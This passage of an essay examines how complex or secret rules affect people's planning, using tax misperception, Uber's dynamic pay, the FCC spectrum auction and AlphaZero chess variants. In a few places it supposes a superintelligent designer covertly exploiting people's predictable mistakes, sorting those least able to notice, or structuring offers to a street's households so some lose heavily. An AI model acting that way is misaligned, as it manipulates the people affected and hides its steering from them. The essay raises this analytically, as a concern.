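Suppose a decorator has four jobs a week at £100 each, and would do all four under any of the taxes considered here. A customer offers her a fifth, in the evening, for another £100. The table shows three schedules that each take £140 from her first four jobs, so her average rate on those jobs is 35 per cent under all three. If she mistakes that for her marginal rate, she expects to keep £65 from the fifth job under any of them.

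| Tax schedule | She would keep from the fifth job | She thinks she would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 35% on everything | £65 | £65 |
| Humped: 10% on the first £200, 60% on the next £200, 10% above that | £90 | £65 |
| Rising: 10% on the first £200, 60% above that | £40 | £65 |

Suppose she values her free evening at £75. If she reads the taxes correctly, she takes the job only under the humped schedule. She is then £15 better off and the government collects another £10, for a total gain of £25. A planner trained on people who always read their taxes correctly would therefore choose the humped schedule, and would put the cost of requiring a flat tax at £25 per decorator.

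But a decorator who uses her average rate turns the job down under all three schedules, so for her the humped schedule achieves no more than the flat one, and the cost of simplicity is zero. If 43 per cent of decorators make her mistake and the rest read the schedule correctly, the cost falls to about £14. If only 9 per cent respond to the marginal rate, as in the experiment with the two accounts, it falls to about £2. A decorator who makes this mistake is also unlikely to learn from experience, because she would have to take the job to see how much of the money she kept.

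The planner in the AI Economist designed taxes for simulated workers who respond correctly to every rate, so its schedule may not be the best one for people. Koster and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training their simulated players on records of human games. When a designer judges rules by what people actually do under them, complex rules lose some of their advantage, and there is less conflict between the best rule and one that people can understand.

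The argument supports legible rules more than simple ones, though. The government could keep the humped schedule and print on every payslip how much of her next £100 the worker would keep. The decorator would then take the job, recovering the whole £25 without any change to the tax.

### Rules that work without being understood

Much of what a tax does, unlike an incentive, doesn't depend on influencing anyone's choices. Each schedule in the table takes £140 from the decorator's first four jobs, and the government can give that money to someone poorer whether or not the decorator knows how it calculated the sum. Economists distinguish this mechanical effect of a tax from its effect on behaviour. Misunderstanding doesn't interfere with the mechanical effect, and it can even help the designer, because people who don't notice a tax don't work less to avoid it. Abeler and Jäger point out that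 a government might want a weak response to a tax on something people would otherwise stop buying, but would want a strong response to a tax on pollution.

A designer could also make use of people's mistakes. Suppose the decorator values her evening at only £50 and is under the rising schedule. She would keep £40 from the job, so she should refuse it, but she accepts because she expects to keep £65. She ends up £10 worse off and the government collects £60, so her error produces a combined gain of £50. A designer who simply added up gains and losses would prefer that she not discover the error.

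People's confusion about taxes may be raising welfare on a large scale. In Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's model of the American income tax, confusion between average and marginal rates raises total welfare by the same amount as a 2.3 per cent windfall in government revenue, or about $32 billion a year. People who underestimate their marginal rate earn more and pay tax on the extra income, and more of the added revenue comes from those with higher incomes. A flat tax would end the confusion, because its average and marginal rates are the same. The model therefore puts the welfare loss from switching to a flat tax 14 per cent higher than it would be if everyone understood their taxes.

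As far as these studies show, nobody designed the American tax system to exploit this mistake. A superintelligence that could accurately predict people's errors could either correct each one or choose rules that exploited it. If it were scored on total welfare, it would favour correction only when that raised the total. If it exploited an error without telling anyone, it would be steering people covertly, even though anyone could look up the schedule. The AI Economist could not do this, because its simulated workers did not misread the schedule. Adding misreadings to make the simulation more realistic would remove that protection, unless the designer's score also counted whether people would make the same choices if they understood the rule.

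The burden would probably fall unevenly. In Abeler and Jäger's experiment, people who scored lower on a measure of mathematical and reasoning ability adjusted less to new taxes in the complex version, but not in the simple one. They mention that a government could deliberately use complexity to sort people, for instance to target welfare programmes at particular groups. A designer with a good model of human error could do this very precisely, and the people it sorted would be those least able to notice.

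## Uber's pay algorithm: rules too fine-tuned to plan around

The decorator would have chosen better if her payslip had shown how much of her next £100 she would keep. Uber's app gives drivers similar information by showing them a sum for each trip, which they can accept or refuse, so they don't have to calculate anything. But they can't predict what they will earn in a week, because Uber works out each offer separately and doesn't publish how.

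### From a formula to an offer

When Uber came to Britain, it charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. Suppose the fare was £3 plus £1.50 a mile and 20p a minute. An eight-mile trip that took 25 minutes would cost the passenger £20, and at the 25 per cent rate the driver would get £15. An American driver told The Markup, in *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), that he used to do such sums on the back of an envelope. Drivers could work out what each kind of trip was worth, though they couldn't be certain of a week's income because they never knew which trips they would get.

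Uber replaced this system with dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of Britain by that summer. The company calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, as Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. It uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that it doesn't disclose. The driver can't work out the company's share because the app doesn't show her the fare, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger.

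Uber's spokesman defended a similar change in America as giving drivers "more control and choice", because they would see the fare and destination before accepting a trip. This is a real gain, since most American drivers had previously learned both only after accepting. But it helps only with the decision to accept a trip, which comes after the driver has decided to work that evening and perhaps signed a three-year lease on a car.

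### What the drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, studied the change using Uber's own records. European and British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use this right, requested the data of 258 British drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

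Adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time that drivers were logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to or carrying a passenger, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. The two sets of figures imply that they were busy for about 60 per cent of their logged-in time before the change and 53 per cent after it. Drivers blamed the extra waiting on the number of new recruits, which could have caused much of the loss under the old formula too. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

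Uber's average share of a fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company had said, but Binns and colleagues found in the records that it had started taking larger shares of larger fares. The company can keep more money this way without changing the average. If it keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £12 of a £30 fare, its shares are 10 and 40 per cent, which average 25, but it keeps £13 out of £40, whereas a fixed share of 25 per cent would have given it £10. What Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose from £8.47 to £11.70, although the paper doesn't say whether these sums allow for inflation.

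Uber said it did "not recognise the figures in this report," according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said that British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each driver receives a weekly summary showing how much went to the driver and how much to Uber. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or they work longer hours. Uber later called the data incomplete and selective, according to GeekWeek's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali*, a Polish news report. This criticism is fairer, because the drivers were volunteers who may have had more reason to complain than most. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes in the same years.

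### How predictable the pay was

To test whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay, the researchers trained simple statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on later years. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, including its length, duration and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it does worse.

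A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made much of what drivers had learned useless.

However, a score of −54 is suspiciously bad. If pay typically differed from the average by £10 a trip, the predictions would typically be wrong by about £74, and no experienced driver would guess that badly. Models trained on 2017 trips also did well, scoring 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, which is odd if the new system had made old knowledge worthless. Uber changed how it recorded fares in early 2022 and apparently changed back a year later, which may explain the score. If the models relied on the affected records, they could have failed without drivers noticing anything unusual. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much value drivers' knowledge lost.

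The following year's result is more informative. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay under the new system was about as predictable as under the old one for someone with a year of pooled records, but an individual driver has far fewer. Even the model would typically be off by more than £3 a trip if pay varied by £10. It also predicts only the pay for a given trip, while a driver's income depends too on which trips she gets and how long she waits for them.

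### Domingo's ninety-sixth ride

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, has studied gig drivers for almost a decade. Dubal's essay *The House Always Wins* begins with a driver named Domingo, who needed one more ride to reach 96 for the week and earn a $100 bonus. He had planned his budget around it. The offers changed every week, and some weeks his friends got one and he didn't.

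The rule for the bonus was very simple. Domingo knew exactly what he had to do, but he couldn't do it unless the app sent him another passenger, and he didn't know how it assigned trips. He also couldn't tell whether there would be a bonus the following week. A simple rule is therefore not much help for planning if meeting its conditions depends on another rule that is hidden.

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) reports that drivers describe variable pay as gambling and trickery. Her evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork, so it is stronger on how unpredictable pay affects people than on how the algorithm works. She also argues that companies use what they know about each worker to set that worker's pay. Uber denies this, telling the American radio station WFDD (2023) that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". Yet its chief executive told investors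 in 2024 that the company was working on the "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. Both statements could be true, because a company can choose which drivers see a trip without changing what the trip pays. The choice of trips a driver sees may affect weekly income as much as the pay for each trip.

An offshoot of Worker Info Exchange took the dispute to a court in Amsterdam in September 2026, on behalf of about 241,000 drivers. The Insider reports in *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* (2026) that Kola Oba, a London driver, was offered £23 for a job and a colleague was offered £27 for the same one. Oba suspects that he was offered less because he had often accepted cheap trips. Uber attributes such gaps to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing. Under either explanation, a driver can't learn what a job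 will pay him by asking a colleague.

### Complex, secret and changing

Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy* quotes Dubal, who writes that companies set wages "in ways unknown to" workers, with "ever-changing formulas using granular data". The rules she describes are secret, changing and complex, and each of these properties makes planning difficult in a different way.

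Suppose Uber had kept its old formula but stopped publishing it. With the rates in the earlier example, a driver would receive £2.25 plus £1.125 a mile and 15p a minute. She could work out those three numbers from three suitably different trips. She still wouldn't know the company's share, but she could plan almost as well as before.

If Uber published a short formula with new rates every Monday, a driver could calculate the pay for any trip that week, but she couldn't tell whether a three-year car lease would be worth it.

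A published formula that stayed fixed for years but used several hundred quantities would cause the same trouble as the parking formula. Even with a program to do the sums, a driver couldn't get an exact figure at breakfast, because nobody knows then how many drivers will be out at six. She would still learn the usual earnings with practice, so complexity alone may disrupt her plans less than constant changes to the formula.

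These problems make each other worse, because a driver needs many more trips to work out a complex secret formula, and frequent changes leave her less time to do it. Planning would be harder still if the formula responded to the driver's own behaviour. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, describes dynamic pay as a way of continually testing what rates workers will accept. If that is right, a driver who gets used to accepting low offers will receive lower ones, and what she has learned about the formula will go out of date because she acted on it.

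### If the designer were benevolent and open

A benevolent designer would avoid some of what happened to Uber's drivers. Uber gains when it pays drivers less for the same fares, but a designer that wanted drivers to do well would have no reason to do this. It could also publish the formula, which would end the secrecy, but the formula would still be complex and would still change.

In 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to know the procedure and rules actually applied to them (Island.is, *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making*, 2025). The court also held that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, and that people should be able to understand how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

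A more capable designer might change the rule more often. It could keep the rule stable only by holding back improvements, as with legal precedent.

The designer might also have good reasons for complexity. Uber says dynamic pay lets it raise rates on unattractive routes, and the old formula handled some of these badly. A driver who takes someone to a remote village at midnight has to drive back with an empty car, but a flat rate per mile pays her no more than it would for a trip across town of the same length and duration. The designer could add a fixed payment for remote places, then adjust it for the hour and the chance of a return passenger, but each improvement would make the formula harder to learn.

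But the designer could keep this complexity out of drivers' pay. It could use any algorithm to send cars to passengers, and pay drivers a fixed hourly rate for agreed shifts. Binns and colleagues suggest something similar, since demand for transport is largely predictable. One driver in their workshops wanted the company to advise people which hours to work. A driver on a fixed rate could plan her month without understanding the dispatch algorithm. She would lose some flexibility, because the company could hardly pay drivers by the hour while letting them log in whenever they liked and refuse any trip. Uber describes this flexibility as the reason people choose to drive for it. Whether a fixed rate would give drivers more agency depends on whether they would rather choose their hours or know what they will earn.

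### Recovering the rule by pooling data

Before they had any data, some drivers asked passengers what they had paid. One learned that a woman had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Drivers can't tell from one trip whether such a split is normal, so they have begun to combine their records. Workers on Shipt, an American delivery app, used a tool called Shipt Calculator to share and compare their pay. A project called FairFare collects drivers' data to estimate how much of each fare American platforms keep. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

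An association of app drivers in Poland spent months gathering reports and login records for British analysts to study. Its representative told Rzeczpospolita, in *Kierowcy Ubera z Polski stawiają zarzuty*, that drivers had long blamed falling earnings on the weather or a bad day. The association now blames the algorithm, which Uber disputes.

Pooled data can reveal patterns that no driver could see alone, such as Uber taking a larger share of larger fares. But pooling is slow. Binns and colleagues worked with the drivers for two years, and Uber may since have changed the algorithm that much of their research describes. Their findings are more useful to drivers for deciding whether to oppose the system than for predicting their upcoming pay.

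### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, would make some of this detective work unnecessary. It covers automated systems that set the pay for individual jobs. Platforms must tell workers, in plain language, the main factors such a system uses, their relative importance, and how a worker's own data and behaviour affect the result. They must do so by the first working day, on request, and before any change that affects working conditions. Workers can also demand an explanation of a particular decision and discuss it with a human. They can have the platform send their data directly to a third party, which would make pooling that data much easier.

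Platforms must also consult the representatives of workers who count as employees before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay the reasonable costs of an expert the representatives choose. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and give the representatives the results. This arrangement is close to Vredenburgh's proposal to give everyone a general description and leave the details to specialists.

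These duties deal mainly with secrecy. The directive requires platforms to give notice of changes, but it doesn't limit how often they make changes or how complex the rules can be. It is also unclear how the notice duty would work for a system that updates itself every day. A driver who reads that local demand matters most, followed by distance and time of day, still can't calculate what she will earn on Thursday. Of the four tests, these duties help most with learning the rule in outline, and much less with predicting how it will treat her.

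Most European workers don't yet have these rights in national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted the necessary legislation by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About ten other member states had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that covered part of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published even a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can sue late governments, and the court may fine them. Britain has left the European Union, so the directive doesn't cover the drivers whose records Binns and colleagues studied.

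## The US spectrum auction: simple offers from a complex system

Uber's drivers can accept or refuse a trip without understanding how the company sets its offers, but that choice does little to help them plan. In 2016 and 2017 the American government also used a complex system to make simple offers, in this case to buy broadcasting licences from the owners of television stations. The incentive auction, as the government called it, served most of them far better. The chairman of the agency in charge said the process had "more moving parts than a Swiss watch", according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But an owner mainly had to decide, each time the price fell, whether she would still sell.

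The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to move frequencies from television to mobile internet. Mobile companies needed the same block of frequencies across the country, so the FCC had to buy out some stations and fit the rest into fewer channels. Stations near each other often can't use the same channel, or even neighbouring ones, without interference.

Congress settled what a station owned in 2012, before the auction. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) explain in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that a station had a right to reach its existing audience on some channel, but not to keep its current channel. If stations had owned their channels, any station could have held out for a very high price, like the last homeowner on the route of a motorway. Under the 2012 law, the FCC could move a station that asked too much to another channel and buy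 out a different station instead.

### What the owner saw and what the software did

A station owner first decided whether to take part at a high opening price. After that, her price could only fall. At each cut, she could accept the lower price or quit for good and stay on the air. If she was still in when the auction ended, she sold at the last price she had accepted.

Before each price cut, software checked whether, if the station's owner quit, there would still be channels for that station and every other station that had already quit or never joined. If so, the price could fall. Otherwise it froze, and the station would sell at that price unless the FCC later decided to clear fewer channels.

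*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three stations worth 100, 300 and 500 to their owners (say, in millions of dollars). Only one can stay on the air. The price offered for each station starts at 900 and falls. At 500, the owner of the most valuable station quits the auction and takes the only channel. The software finds no room for the other two, so their prices freeze and the FCC buys them for 500 each.

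With three stations, anyone could do the check by hand, but the real auction had to find room among 2,993 American and Canadian stations, with 2.7 million rules about which pairs could not use which channels. The number of possible assignments has more than 4,300 digits, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Leyton-Brown and his co-authors, who advised the FCC, used a computer to search a vast number of combinations of existing methods for one that worked well on problems from simulated auctions. The resulting program solved over 96 per cent of new test problems within a minute, compared with about 80 per cent for the best ready-made program.

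When the program ran out of time, the auction froze the price as if there were no room. The government might then pay more than it needed to, but the owner never had to sell for less than she had agreed to.

The FCC set each station's offer by multiplying a single falling base price by a weight for that station. The weight was proportional to the square root of the product of the population the station served and the number of stations it might interfere with. A station that reached four times as many people as another, with the same number of possible conflicts, therefore got offers twice as high. The largest opening offer was $900 million.

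### What the auction bought, and at what cost

The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz of spectrum, or 21 television channels. Buying it from the stations would have cost $86.4 billion, but the mobile companies would pay only about $23 billion, so the FCC reduced the target three times, to 84 MHz. Of that, 70 MHz went to mobile licences. The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) lists winning bids of $19,768,437,378 from the mobile companies and $10,054,676,822 for the 175 winning stations, with at least $7.3 billion left to reduce the federal deficit.

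The FCC could have asked every owner for a sealed statement of her lowest price, computed the best possible set of stations to buy, and paid each owner by a formula that gave her no reason to misstate her price. But nobody could do the computation. Leyton-Brown and colleagues never solved the national problem exactly, even with weeks on powerful machines. They could solve it for a region around New York, where they compared the two methods in simulations. The stations that the falling-price auction took off the air were worth between 0.8 and 10 per cent more than those in the best solution, and it paid owners 14 to 30 per cent less than the sealed method would have. The designers were testing their own auction, but their results suggest that the FCC lost little by using the simpler method.

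### Why honest bidding is obvious

Suppose an owner values her station at $20 million and the current offer is $30 million. If she quits now, she keeps the station. If she stays in and plans to quit once the offer drops below $20 million, she will end up with either the station or at least $20 million, so even the worst result of staying is as good as quitting. Once the offer falls to $18 million, she should quit, because she can no longer sell for more than $18 million. She can work this out without knowing anything about the software or the other owners.

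Li (2017) turns this reasoning into a definition in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest play is best whatever the others do. It is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a player might first depart from honest play, the best outcome she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by staying honest.

A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Someone who values the prize at $10 may be tempted to bid $11, because that bid could win the prize for $8 while a bid of $10 could lose. To see the mistake, she has to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid. If the highest rival bid is $8, she wins and pays $8 with either bid. Bidding $11 instead of $10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11,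 and then she pays more than the prize is worth to her.

To test whether the difference matters, Li had 144 students bid for money prizes in groups of four. Half the groups used the sealed auction and half used a clock auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. In theory both formats lead to the same price, but the clock auction was 31 percentage points more likely to close within $2 of it. Practice reduced errors in both formats, but they remained larger with sealed bids. The average error fell from $3.19 in the first five rounds to $1.77 in the next five with the clock, and from $8.04 to $4.99 with sealed bids.

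The result was starker in an even simpler task, in which four players divided four money prizes. They either took turns picking a prize or submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in the same order of priority. Nobody could gain by ranking a smaller sum above a larger one, yet 36 per cent of the games with lists ended differently from how they would have if everyone had ranked the prizes honestly, compared with 7 per cent of the games with turns. When Li ran the task once with new students and prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40 and 8 per cent.

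A mechanism can be obvious in this sense and still be hard. Li points out that a multiple-choice maths quiz counts as obviously strategy-proof because the right answer is always best, however hard it is to find. Presentation matters too. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) repeated the auction experiment in *Obviousness around the clock*. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they report that what people learn from feedback depends largely on how they see it.

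### Promises that people can check

Li also proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those a designer can run using only promises that each person could catch it breaking. This matters when people can't follow the designer's calculations. A station owner would notice if her price went up, or if the FCC tried to buy her station at a price she had refused. As long as the FCC kept its promises to do neither, honest bidding was her best choice, even if the software was faulty or someone had leaked the other bids. Under the sealed method, she would have had to trust that the calculations were correct and that the bids stayed secret.

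The promises don't cover the software's mistakes, however. Suppose the software should have frozen the price of that $20 million station at $50 million but wrongly found room for it, and the price fell to $30 million before it froze. The owner was still right to stay in, and she came out $10 million ahead. But she missed out on another $20 million and had no way to find out.

Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, note that auctions of this kind protect the privacy of the winners. The price offered for a station stops falling when the auctioneer needs that station, so the auctioneer never learns how much less the owner would have accepted. Uber's drivers have no such protection if, as the TUC suspects, the company keeps testing what they will accept. The protection would also be weaker for station owners if the auction were held every year, because those who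 quit reveal roughly what their stations are worth to them.

A superintelligence could presumably hide far more complexity behind equally simple choices, but not for every problem. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena each own a flat and want to swap. Priya likes Tom's best, then Lena's, then her own. Under a well-known procedure called top trading cycles, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. But if Priya has to answer first and honestly names Tom's flat, Tom and Lena may swap with each other and leave her with her own, whereas she might have got Lena's flat by naming it. Li proves that with three or more people, no version of the procedure makes honesty obviously best, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one.

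Li notes that when several goods are sold at once, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism sometimes can't achieve the best result either. But if the goods are substitutes and buyers' values are independent, there is always one that achieves at least half of the best expected welfare.

### Owners with several stations

The argument for honest bidding assumes that the owner has one station to sell. In the three-station example, suppose one firm owns the stations worth 100 and 300. If it bids honestly, it sells both for 500 each and gains 600 in total. If it instead kept the station worth 300 out of the auction, that station would take the only channel, and the prices of the other two would freeze at the opening level of 900. The firm would then sell its other station for 900 and gain 800.

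The FCC would pay 1,800 instead of 1,000 for two stations. If the stations' values reflect how well they serve viewers, viewers would also be worse served, because the station worth 500 would close and the one worth 300 would stay on the air.

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what each American station was worth as a business and simulated the auction with and without such withholding. In the simulations, withholding raised the government's payments by 13.5 per cent when the target was 84 MHz and by 42.4 per cent when it was 126 MHz. Owners with a single station, who only had to bid honestly, gained almost as much from the higher prices as those who withheld.

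The simulations assume that owners know one another's values, and they predict much lower payments than the FCC made. But the behaviour of some owners is consistent with them. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary by the same researchers, describes three private equity firms that bought 48 stations before the auction for at least $380 million. They gave up only 19 in the auction and sold another 26 soon afterwards. They generally profited on the 19 and lost money on the 26, as one would expect if they had bought some stations mainly to keep them out of the auction.

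The auction's designers knew about the problem, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues mention it in a footnote, but it was not rare. Of the 482 owners in the researchers' sample, 302 had only one station, so the simple advice was right for most owners. But those owners held fewer than a fifth of the 1,670 stations. Many of the other stations belonged to owners whose stations were too far apart to affect each other's prices much, so fewer than four fifths of the stations had an owner with a real reason to withhold.

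A further rule could have removed most of the incentive. Doraszelski and colleagues propose that if an owner keeps one station out of the auction, she must also keep out any of her stations with a higher weight in the price formula. They estimate that this would have cut the extra payments by 71 to 89 per cent. The rule would have given owners of several stations more to think about, but an owner of one station could have ignored it.

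### What the owners could not see

The FCC published its price formula and every station's weight before the auction, so an owner could work out why her opening offer was twice her neighbour's, but not why her price later froze at $40 million rather than $25 million. That depended on when other owners had quit, which the FCC kept confidential, and on what the software had found. During the auction she saw only her own price and a rough indication, in three bands, of how much room was left for her. In terms of menu size, she faced the shortest possible menu, one offer at a time, but she knew very little about how other owners' decisions and the software had shaped it.

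She could therefore predict that she wouldn't sell for less than her station was worth to her, but not whether she would sell at all. If she was thinking of hiring a newsreader in the spring of 2016, she might have had to wait until 2017 to learn whether the station would still exist.

The effects on broadcasting were even harder to foresee, and viewers had no part in the bidding. FCC (2017) figures show that 987 stations had to change channel over 39 months, compared with the 175 that sold, and an owner could not avoid a move by refusing every offer. The FCC set aside up to $1.75 billion for moving costs. TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion* reports that 30 of the sellers moved to a lower band and 133 planned to share another station's channel, leaving 12 likely to go dark. Nieman Lab (2017) reports that the official list of stations going off the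 air included 23 non-commercial ones, but the list did not separate stations that would close from those that would share.

Even inside the FCC, it was unclear how the rules had led to the results. When bidding closed, Commissioner Michael O'Rielly called for "significant review" of how the rules and design had affected the outcome, according to Fortune's *FCC's TV-for-Mobile Auction* (2017). The FCC later released data on who took part and what they bid, which let outsiders begin to examine this themselves.

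### A simple choice inside someone else's plan

The station owners' choice was worth having largely because refusing left them with something they already knew how to plan around. By law, an owner who quit the auction kept her audience and her business. An Uber driver also faces a simple choice between yes and no, but a driver who turns down a trip waits without pay and doesn't know what the next offer will be.

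The owners also had some say in the plan before the auction. Congress passed the law that defined their rights, the FCC published its rules two years before bidding began, and the broadcasters' trade association challenged the rules in court and lost in 2015. To take part in that argument, people needed to know what the auction was for and whom it might harm, but not how the software worked. If a superintelligence wrote the plan and offered people only the final choice, they would lose this earlier opportunity, and they couldn't tell from the offer that they had lost it.

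Simple offers can also mislead people about their own interests when one person's decision changes what another has to lose. Li's analysis of auctions assumes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, whatever the others do. Congress made this roughly true for stations by protecting their coverage, but what a house is worth to its owner depends partly on whether the neighbors stay.

Suppose ten households on a street each value their home at £500,000 while everyone stays, but at £300,000 once four have left and the local shop has closed. A designer that wants the land offers four of them £510,000 and, after they leave, offers the other six £310,000. Each offer is easy to understand and better than refusing, so every household accepts. The first four end up £10,000 better off than before, and the other six end up £190,000 worse off. Those six would have voted to keep the street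 as it was. If the designer foresaw this and told nobody, it steered the households covertly.

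## Chess variants tested by AlphaZero: simple rules, hidden consequences

The households on that street understood each offer, but not what would happen once four of them had accepted. Chess shows how large this gap between knowing a rule and knowing its consequences can be, even when nobody hides anything. A child can learn the rules in an afternoon, and both players see the whole board. Yet after centuries of play, nobody has proved what the result of perfect play would be, although many people believe it would be a draw.

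A chess player knows exactly which moves the rules allow and what counts as checkmate. But whether a move helps her depends on her opponent's reply, her answer to that reply, and so on. A new rule can alter the options at every step, so its effects are hard to work out from its wording alone. People used to learn them only by playing under the new rule for years. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had a computer program do the equivalent of decades of human play in a day.

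### Nine one-sentence changes

The researchers tested nine variants of chess. In ordinary chess, a pawn moves one square forward, or two on its first move. Castling moves the king towards safety at the side of the board and a rook towards the centre in a single move. Stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is a draw.

| Variant | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Nobody may castle |
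| No-castling (10) | Nobody may castle in the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns may move only one square at a time |
| Stalemate=win | A player who stalemates the opponent wins |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move one or two squares forward from anywhere |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from their starting row or the row in front of it |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also move one square back, but not behind their starting row |
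| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces |

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a game from its rules, without using any human games. For each position, its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates the likely result. A search then follows those moves many steps ahead. The program plays against itself repeatedly, and the results train the network to make better estimates.

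Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate network for each variant. Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. To vary the games, the researchers chose each side's first ten moves partly at random. They couldn't check that the networks were equally strong, but they thought this was a reasonable assumption because the rule changes were small. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied the games and described what playing each variant would be like.

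### What the games were like

The table compares ordinary chess with three of the variants, using the game counts in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. White's score counts a win as one point and a draw as half, so 50 per cent means moving first gave no advantage. The last three columns give each piece's estimated value in pawns, based on how well an extra piece of that kind predicted the result.

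| Variant | Draws at 1 second a move | Draws at 1 minute a move | White's score at 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 88% | 98% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | 84% | 97% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Torpedo | 72% | 89% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 88% | 98% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Torpedo changed the results most. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen, and faster pawns are harder to stop, so fewer games were drawn and moving first gave White a bigger advantage.

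Pieces are worth much less relative to pawns in Pawn-sideways than in ordinary chess, even though the draw rate and White's score are similar. Kramnik found some of the play "alien". Giving up a knight for two pawns, usually a mistake in ordinary chess, is often a good trade in Pawn-sideways, and a player who relied on the old values would turn it down.

The averages also don't show how much results changed in particular openings. In the Chigorin Defence, a way for Black to start the game that experts consider slightly inferior but playable, White won 197 of 1,000 games at one second a move under ordinary rules and 720 under Pawn-sideways. The researchers write that the opening doesn't look lost to a human, because White's advantage builds up slowly. A rule change can therefore leave the overall result almost the same and still put people who planned on a particular opening at a severe disadvantage.

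The number of moves that a variant's rules allow is a poor guide to how many are worth choosing, and so to how much freedom players have. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot distinguished the moves that the rules allow from the far fewer that a strong player would seriously consider. Tomašev and colleagues estimated the number of these plausible moves from how widely AlphaZero's network spread probability across the legal moves. In ordinary chess, they found about 2.6 trillion plausible ways for the two players to make their first ten moves. The estimate was about 30,000 times as high for Pawn one square, which removes options, and half as high for Torpedo, which adds them.

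### How much people could have guessed

Kramnik had expected that a ban on castling would help White, and it did, though only slightly. So a person could predict at least the direction of the effect without AlphaZero. But few people have a world champion's experience, and before anyone had played, it would have been easy to argue either way. Tomašev and colleagues say that with kings more exposed, players might attack more, or they might be too worried about their own king to attack at all.

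Experts had also argued for years about whether counting stalemate as a win would greatly reduce draws in top-level chess. AlphaZero's games didn't settle the argument. Kramnik judged the effect to be minor. Alayan, in *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, replied that the share of games with a winner had risen from 11.8 to 13.9 per cent at one second a move, which he called very substantial. That change cut draws by about 2 per cent and raised wins by about 18 per cent. At one minute a move, the number of games with a winner rose from 21 to 29 in a thousand. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, gives an 87 per cent probability that the variant produces fewer draws at that speed.

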